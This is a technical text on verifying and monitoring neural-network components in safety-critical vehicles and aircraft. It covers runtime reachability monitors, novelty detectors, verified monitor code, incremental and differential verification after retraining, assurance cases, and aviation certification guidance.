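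### Reachability analysis during a mission

One inequality is enough to decide when a car on a straight road should brake, but for a vehicle that turns or drifts, the monitor can compute a reachable set during operation. This is much easier than the same analysis before deployment, because the monitor starts from the vehicle's current state, predicts only a short time ahead and already has the network's command, so it doesn't need to analyse the network.

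*Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues) demonstrates this on a small racing car. A large image network steers the car at 1 metre per second, and the monitor computes where each steering command could take it (the reachable set). If this set touches an obstacle, a simpler controller drives the car at 0.7 metres per second towards gaps between obstacles. The car collided only when it ran without the monitor. In timing tests with two learned controllers and 20 runs for each, the analysis took 7 to 20 milliseconds on average on a small onboard computer, during which the car moves at most 2 centimetres.

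Even if a set avoids every obstacle for a short time, the fallback may be unable to avoid them afterwards. For the full Simplex guarantee, engineers would also have to show that the fallback can recover from every state in the set. Karsai and colleagues present no such proof for the simpler controller.

The underwater vehicle from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme is a harder case. It is built on a low-cost BlueROV and, according to Farrell and colleagues, must cope with ocean currents, slow sonar updates, limited communication and no GPS. Its equations of motion are only partly known, but reachability analysis during the mission can include this uncertainty. For example, if the current might push the vehicle at up to 0.3 metres per second in any direction, the set of possible positions after 5 seconds extends 1.5 metres further on every side.

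In the DARPA work, Karsai and colleagues also analysed an underwater vehicle by combining the network that chooses its speed and heading with a model of its motion. They showed that the vehicle doesn't hit an obstacle within one control step. But their measured run times are for the racing car, and Farrell and colleagues describe the method without giving results from missions. The evidence that the analysis is fast and precise enough under water is therefore weak.

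### What ASTM F3269 asks for

Aviation software must do what its requirements state and nothing else. Developers usually show this by tracing each part of the program to a requirement, which is impossible for a neural network's weights.

Under ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, an aircraft may contain "complex functions" such as neural networks, but developers should limit their effect on flight. A monitor must detect unsafe behaviour, and the system must then switch to a safe alternative. The network may still contain what Cofer calls surprises, but the architecture must prevent them from affecting safety. NASA has flight-tested a related design for unmanned aircraft in cities. Ancel (2024) describes assurance software that runs independently of the unassured autopilot, assesses risk during flight and can trigger an emergency procedure automatically or through a pilot.

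The Collins design follows the 2017 edition of the standard. According to Cofer's 2020 talk, the long-term goal, which was not yet a rule, was for the US aviation regulator to accept the monitors and architecture as sufficient, so that developers could improve the complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified.

Cofer also asks whether the monitor and the fallback can be easier to verify than the network. On a taxiway they can be, because GPS provides the aircraft's position without any learned component. A pedestrian detector is much harder to monitor, because the monitor would itself have to detect any pedestrian the network missed.

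### Detecting unfamiliar images

When engineers can't check the output independently, they can monitor the input. A novelty detector estimates whether an image resembles the training data and raises an alarm if it doesn't. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Koutsoukos) describes detectors based on conformal prediction.

In one version, a neural network compresses each image and reconstructs it. The reconstruction error serves as a score for how strange the image is, because the network usually reconstructs familiar images better. The detector then calculates p, the share of images in a calibration set with an equal or higher score. If 58 of 5,841 calibration images meet that condition, p is about 0.01.

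One small value of p can be chance, so the detector combines several into

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε · pₖ^(ε − 1) dε.

Five values of 0.5 give M ≈ 0.3, while five values of 0.01 give M ≈ 8,000. An alarm sounds when M, or its logarithm, exceeds a threshold.

If the values of p were independent and uniformly distributed for familiar images, M would average 1, and the chance of reaching 8,000 would be at most 1 in 8,000. But successive camera images are similar, so one odd shadow can produce a series of small values. Koutsoukos acknowledges that the values from a sequence of images are not guaranteed to be independent or uniform. Even if they were, the limit would apply only to false alarms, not to unfamiliar images that the detector misses.

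In one test, Koutsoukos trained the detector on airport images of aeroplanes and ground vehicles and treated people as the unfamiliar class. The test set had 3,249 familiar images and 1,135 unfamiliar ones. The area under the detector's ROC curve was about 0.85, which means the detector would score a randomly chosen unfamiliar image higher than a randomly chosen familiar one about 85% of the time. This is a modest result for a monitor that should notice a person on a taxiway.

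A novelty detector can provide evidence that a previously measured error rate may no longer apply. It can't establish that a particular output is right, because a network may classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one wrongly.

### Late alarms, false alarms and fallbacks that are not safe

A detector that waits for several images is less likely to react to a single odd one, but it reacts later. Koutsoukos tested his detectors on an emergency braking system that processes 20 images a second at speeds of up to 100 km/h. Waiting for ten images takes half a second, and at 100 km/h the car travels almost 14 metres in that time.

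A monitor can't check some assumptions until the fallback is acting. On the wet road in the stop-sign example, a model monitor could detect after a tenth of a second of braking that the car has slowed by 0.3 metres per second instead of 0.5. But the car can't brake any harder, and it is already too close to stop in time. To avoid this, engineers would have to measure the road's grip earlier or choose a threshold that is safe on a wet road.

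Cautious thresholds cause more unnecessary interventions. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the vehicle will stop unnecessarily about 36 times an hour. To reduce this to one false alarm in 100 hours, the chance per check must be no more than 1 in 3.6 million. Operators may switch off a monitor that interrupts them too often, and sudden braking can cause a collision.

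Simplex also requires a state that is safe to stay in. A car park shuttle can usually stop, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The Collins flight demonstration needed a second planner for this reason. If neither plan keeps the two aircraft apart, the selector has no safe choice.

### Proving that the monitor itself is correct

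A bug in a monitor can cancel the protection it was meant to provide. Scott and colleagues distinguish validating that the monitor's specification expresses what engineers want from verifying that the compiled program meets that specification. Engineers have to do both, and the CopilotVerifier tool by Scott and colleagues addresses verification.

Each time Copilot translates a monitor's specification into C, CopilotVerifier tries to prove that the C program is equivalent to the specification. It treats both as systems that move from one state to the next. It shows that their starting states correspond, and that from any corresponding states, one step with the same input triggers the same responses and leads to states that also correspond. By induction, the two behave identically for any sequence of inputs. For the thermostat, the proof has to show that the five temperatures in the C program's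 memory always match the last five values in the specification.

The tool also checks that the C program can't crash, or that it crashes only when the specification does. For example, C doesn't define the result of adding two integers when the sum is too large for the number format, so the tool has to rule this out.

CopilotVerifier revealed several bugs when its developers ran it on Copilot's own test examples. Some made the C program access memory incorrectly, and others produced wrong code. In one case, the function that returns a number's sign gave 1 for an input of 0, although the specification required 0. Copilot's developers have fixed these bugs. The project took just under a year, far less effort than verifying a whole compiler usually takes, because the tool checks each translated monitor separately.

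The proof covers the C code after its translation into LLVM, an intermediate language that compilers use, but not the final step to machine code. VeriPhy's proof covers that step because VeriPhy uses CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof. VeriPhy also deals with rounding by calculating an interval for each quantity. If the interval is too wide to show that a monitored condition holds, VeriPhy treats the condition as violated.

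Bohrer and colleagues list what users of VeriPhy still have to trust, including the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code), the solver for arithmetic, and the protection that stops the untrusted controller from overwriting the monitor's memory. Their proof also treats sensor readings as exact. On the test robot, the laser sensor's distance readings were wrong by up to 3 centimetres, and it detected only about 94% of obstacles, so even a correct monitor couldn't react to the rest.

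## Verifying again after the system or its surroundings change

After deploying a vehicle, engineers retrain its networks, replace its sensors and send it to new places. Each change can invalidate some of the earlier verification evidence. How much they have to redo depends on whether the change affects the model M, the assumptions A or the property P.

| Change | Evidence it can invalidate | Evidence that may survive |
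|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Every proof and error rate for that network | Proofs about other components, if the network still meets its guarantee |
| Compressed network | The same, and any analysis of rounding errors | The same |
| New sensor | Error rates measured with the old sensor; assumptions about noise and delay | Proofs that use only the perception guarantee |
| Wider operational design domain | Assumptions about roads, light and other traffic | Proofs whose assumptions still hold in the new conditions |
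| Revised requirement | The proof that the contracts imply the requirement | Component proofs; recordings, which a program can check against the new formula |

### Checking only the component that changed

Contracts reduce how much has to be verified again after an update. In the braking example, the planner and the brakes depend on the perception network only through its guarantee that the distance error is at most 1 metre. If a retrained network still meets that guarantee, the assume–guarantee rule gives the same conclusion, and the proofs for the planner and the brakes do not have to be redone.

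The guarantee for a camera network usually comes from data, so engineers have to measure the errors again when the network changes. Higher average accuracy isn't enough, because a new network can do better on most images and worse on a few that matter. A change in driving conditions can also break the contract of a component that nobody changed. For example, if the operator wants to drive on wet roads, the perception network may pass every test, but the brakes no longer stop the car within the 12 metres their contract requires.

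Frequent updates also weaken statistical evidence. Suppose engineers test each release on fresh images and approve it only if the test supports the required error rate with 95% confidence. A network that just misses the requirement then has up to a 5% chance of passing. Over 20 such releases, the chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the engineers reuse the same images, they may also gradually fit the network to the test.

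### Starting from the old search tree

When engineers have proved a property of the network itself, a verifier can reuse part of that proof. The small network from the branch-and-bound example computed

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and the verifier proved y ≤ 1.2 by dividing the inputs into three cases. Suppose retraining changes the last layer to

y = 1.1 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.05 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

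The three cases still cover every input, because each depends only on the signs of the two ReLU inputs. In the new network, y is at most 1.05 in one case and 1.1 in the other two, so the property still holds. Checking this takes three bound calculations. A fresh search would take five, because it would first try to prove the property with no splits and then with one, and fail both times.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the tree of cases from the first proof. Reusing the tree unchanged saves nearly half of the bound calculations, because IVAN checks only the n final cases and skips the n − 1 nodes above them. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds in the first proof and favors those that worked well. If an old case can no longer be proved, IVAN splits it further, so the method remains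 sound and complete. In its best result, the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28 and the time fell from 76 seconds to under 2.

The table shows IVAN's total speed-up over verifying from scratch on image classifiers. A value below 1 means that reuse was slower. The first two columns are for quantised networks, and the last two are for networks whose weights were all changed at random by the stated amount.

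| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, basic | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.05 |

For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the speed-up was 9.5-fold with 16-bit weights and 3.1-fold with 8-bit weights. The speed-up shrinks as the network changes more, because the old splits no longer suit the new network. With 10% changes, reuse was slower than verifying from scratch for four of the five image classifiers. Ugare and colleagues expect fine-tuning to change a network less than even the 2% test does, but they did not test any fine-tuned networks.

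IVAN was compared with verifiers from before 2023, but the fastest tools in the 2026 competition solved most ACAS Xu problems in a few seconds. If a new proof takes so little time, engineers gain little from reusing an old one.

A later tool, Olive, searches first where a counterexample seems likely. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that Olive clearly outperforms IVAN when the updated network violates the property and does about as well when the property holds. This is useful because engineers want to learn quickly if an update is faulty.

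Pruning deletes connections or whole neurons, so parts of the old tree may refer to neurons that no longer exist. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) therefore stores the conditions that made each case impossible. In the small example, z₁ ≤ 0 rules out y > 1.2 whatever the sign of z₂. A smallest sufficient set of conditions like this is called a minimal unsat core. For the new network, the solver first checks whether each old core still rules out a violation, and searches again only where one does not.

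The old cores survived quantisation well. For ACAS Xu networks, at least 90% of them remained valid in every case, and all of them did in 17.4% of cases. They survived pruning less reliably. When Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from small digit classifiers, over 80% of the cores remained valid in about half the cases, but no more than 20% did in a sixth of the cases. Li and Li report that their method was on average 14.1 times faster than a plain solver for quantised networks and 9.2 times faster for pruned ones. They wrote the plain solver, so these figures don't show that the method is faster than a leading verifier. In three of the pruned cases, the method was much slower than the plain solver.

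### Reusing work when the requirement changes

If engineers revise a requirement but leave the network unchanged, the verifier can reuse earlier results about the network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that records combinations of ReLU signs the verifier has ruled out and skips them in related questions about the same network. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times. A combination ruled out for one range of inputs is also impossible for any range inside it, but if engineers widen the range, the verifier has to check the combination again.

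Proof templates work inside the network. A template is a set of values at some hidden layer from which a verifier has already proved the property. If the values for a new question lie inside that set, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, estimate the speed-up as

S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

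where L is the number of layers, k the template's layer, ρ the share of questions that match a template, and c the relative cost of making and checking templates. With seven layers, a template at layer 2 and a cost of 0.1, S is about 1.35 if half the questions match. If only a tenth match, S is 0.97, and the templates waste time.

Das and colleagues found that match rates vary widely with the training method and the property. A template that covers many questions has to allow for every neuron that could be on or off in any of them, which may make it too imprecise to prove anything. Their tool, FastCert, first samples a few questions to estimate whether templates will help, and uses none if they probably won't. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the previous template method.

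### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification compares the new network with the old one directly. In the small example, the old output never exceeds 1.0 and the limit is 1.2, so the new network is safe if its output is never more than 0.2 higher. The two networks differ by

0.1 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.05 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so the difference is at most 0.15. The new output is therefore at most 1.15, and the property holds.

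Suppose a larger update changes the last two weights to 1.15 and 1.1. The bound on the difference is then 0.25, which allows an output of 1.25 and so does not prove the property. The property still holds, because the new output never exceeds 1.15, but engineers need another method to prove it. Small updates can also add up. After two updates that each change the output by up to 0.15, the output may differ from the original network's by 0.30, so engineers have to compare each release with the last network they verified directly.

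The method depends on tracking the difference at every layer. If a verifier bounds the two networks separately with intervals, it finds that the old output lies between 0 and 2 and the new one between 0 and 2.15. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by more than 2. Even two identical networks would appear to differ, whereas a verifier that tracks the difference finds exactly 0, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates. For a layer whose weights change from W to W′ and whose inputs change from x to x′, the difference before the activation function is

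W′x′ − Wx = W′(x′ − x) + (W′ − W)x.

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the new weights. A ReLU never increases a difference. If the weights are similar, both terms stay small.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) implements differential verification in a tool called VeryDiff and compares the tool with α,β-CROWN on pruned networks, some of which were trained further after pruning. Two of the tasks were to prove ε-equivalence, meaning that the two networks' outputs differ by less than ε for every input in a given set. The speed-ups cover problems that both tools solved.

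| Task | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, ε-equivalence | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Handwritten digits, ε-equivalence | 352 | 175 | 517, possibly exaggerated |
| Particle jets at CERN, same class when the old network is confident | 77 | 18 | 325 |

α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples for the digit networks (110 against 62), so engineers who suspect that an update has gone wrong might run it first.

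Engineers who update a classifier often want to know whether the old and new networks choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues show that differential verification doesn't help with this in general. If the old network's two best scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in either can reverse their order. They therefore require agreement only where the old network's confidence is at least δ. A confidence of 0.9, for example, means that the best score exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the update changes each score by less than half that gap, the class stays the same.

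This property covers large sets of inputs, but it depends on the old network's confidence. If the old network classifies a lorry as open sky with high confidence, an equivalent replacement will do the same.

Verifying a modified network can also establish results about the original. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026), a verifier analyses a pruned network because it is easier to check. If pruning changes no score by more than τ, and the pruned network's winning score leads by more than 2τ throughout a set of inputs, the original network gives the same answer on those inputs. The factor of 2 covers the case where the winning score falls by τ while a rival rises by τ.

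*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff beyond changes in weights, to networks whose activation functions engineers have replaced with polynomials so that the networks can run on encrypted data. *SimCert* (2026) certifies that a compressed network behaves like the original, but only with a stated probability.

None of these results covers a fine-tuned foundation model. For large models, *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a more modest check, a certificate proving that the weights changed only in a permitted way, for example by a low-rank update, which relatively few numbers can describe. The checker doesn't need to see the weights. The check can expose a supplier who altered more of the model than agreed, but it proves nothing about behaviour, so a permitted change could still make the model unsafe.

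### Systems that keep learning in service

A vehicle that learns while it operates may change its weights thousands of times a day. Engineers can handle this in three main ways.

Developers can verify each update before releasing it. The vehicle collects data, a separate copy of the network learns from it, and the new weights reach the vehicle only after passing the same checks as any other release. Every version in use then has its own verification evidence, but the vehicle can't adapt to a problem on the day it occurs, and each update requires new proofs and tests.

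A proof that covers a range of weights can reduce the delay. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval and verifies all the networks within those intervals at once. In the small example, the two ReLU outputs never sum to more than 1, so the network's output stays at or below 1.2 for any last-layer weights between 0 and 1.2. Learning can change these weights within that range without requiring a new proof. If a weight leaves the range, engineers have to choose and verify a new one. In a deeper network, wide intervals make the bounds looser, so the verifier may be able to prove the property only for ranges too narrow for useful learning.

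*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) starts from a proved model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The learning program may choose only actions that the model permits, much as if a shield enforced the limit. Its weights can change at any time because the safety proof doesn't depend on them. If a model monitor detects that the vehicle no longer moves as the model predicts, the program may try actions outside the permitted set to get back to conditions that the model describes.

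The vehicle can't adopt a better behaviour if the model rules it out, and the proof doesn't show that what the vehicle learns is useful. The method also doesn't suit perception, because a pedestrian detector doesn't choose actions.

**Freezing the model** keeps the weights the same until engineers release a new version, so proofs about the network remain valid. But the vehicle can't adjust to distribution shift, for example when a city repaints its crossings or a new type of scooter appears.

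Freezing the weights and verifying each release is at present the most defensible combination for a perception network in a safety-critical vehicle. Restricting actions is more attractive for controllers that work with a few measured quantities, where engineers can write down a model and check it during operation.

### The assurance case

After several updates, the evidence about a vehicle includes proofs about some versions, test results from others and field data from a changing fleet. An assurance case, such as a safety case, connects this evidence to a claim about the whole system.

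The argument has a main claim, which depends on smaller claims, and each of these depends on evidence or an explicit assumption. For the braking car, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays more than 1 metre from stationary obstacles | Proof that the three contracts imply the requirement | Proof |
| The planner commands braking in time | Proof of the planner's contract | Proof |
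| Distance errors above 1 metre occur on fewer than 0.1% of images | 3,000 independent test images without such an error | Estimate |
| The car stops within 12 metres | Brake tests on dry roads | Test |
| The car operates only on dry roads | A rain sensor and a rule for stopping | Test and monitor |

This layout shows a gap in the argument. The proof assumes that the error never exceeds 1 metre, but the estimate allows a larger error on up to one image in a thousand. The main claim can therefore be no stronger than the estimate, and a reviewer should ask what happens on the images with larger errors.

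The underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable has an argument of this kind. Its engineers used bowtie diagrams, which show the possible causes and consequences of a dangerous event, and Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw an assurance case. According to Farrell and colleagues, the evidence includes verification of the networks that interpret sonar images, analysis of parts of the closed loop, and simulation.

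Farrell and colleagues also describe a drone for inspecting mines. To stay safe, it must retrace its path and land if it fails, for instance when it loses its signal. The engineers analysed the hazards, wrote safety requirements and checked for dependent failures, in which one cause disables several protections at once. They tested with a laboratory drone and a simulator that included people and obstacles. Machine learning was not central to the system, but the same structure would suit a learned component.

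### How field data can weaken a claim

Field data can contradict an assumption or change an estimate. A single reliable measurement of a 1.4-metre error disproves the assumption that errors never exceed 1 metre, so the proof no longer supports the claim about the car.

Engineers can check an estimated failure rate by counting failures in service. Suppose they claimed that fewer than 0.1% of images lead to an error above 1 metre, but 25 of the car's first 10,000 images in service do. At a true rate of 0.1%, they would expect about 10. The observed rate is 0.25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16% to 0.37% if the images are independent, so they must withdraw the claim.

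The details of the errors may show how to repair the argument. If 20 of the 25 errors happened with the sun low ahead of the car, the operator could exclude those conditions until engineers have retrained the network. Engineers should test the narrower claim on new images, because they chose the exclusion after seeing these errors.

A lack of recorded errors is weak evidence if nobody can recognise an error. Engineers therefore need independent measurements, such as those from a survey-grade position sensor on some vehicles. Drivers' reports are a biased sample because drivers tend to report sudden braking but not an obstacle that the network missed at a distance.

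Topcu and colleagues recommend stating what an assurance argument does and does not guarantee, and how sensitive it is to changes in its context. They also want the argument to adapt continually as that context changes, in a way that everyone affected can follow. For this to work, engineers have to record the network version, sensor and conditions behind the evidence for each claim, so that when one of these changes, they can find every claim that depends on it.

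### What aviation guidance accepts

A developer also has to convince a regulator. In aviation, three bodies of guidance will largely determine what evidence regulators accept for learned components. As of late 2026, they consist mainly of concept papers, roadmaps and an unfinished standard. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that these do not amount to a single certification regime.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that a developer managed a network's data, training and verification properly. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them. The paper addresses models that are trained before approval and then frozen, and defers learning in service to later work. EASA also expects developers to plan which operational data they will record for continued safety assessment, so that evidence collection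 continues after approval. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

EASA and Collins Aerospace examined the role of proofs in a 2023 study called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), using the example of a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. The properties they considered included stability, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the estimate, and monotonicity, meaning for example that greater wear never increases the estimated life. These properties suit formal verification because engineers can specify them without knowing the correct estimate for every input. Proving them doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, which still requires data.

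SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly developing a process standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The planned first edition covers only models trained offline. Grosvenor and colleagues still list the standard as in development in 2026.

The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats them as separate assurance problems. The roadmap sets out planned work and does not set certification requirements.

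Under existing aviation rules, a change to an approved design needs its own approval, and major changes face a more demanding process than minor ones. A developer who retrains a frozen network on a certified aircraft would therefore have to show that the new version is acceptable. A proof that the new version stays within a small distance of the old one could support the application, but the developer and the regulator would have to agree on how much weight to give that proof. The long-term goal that Cofer describes for approved monitors depends on the same kind of agreement.
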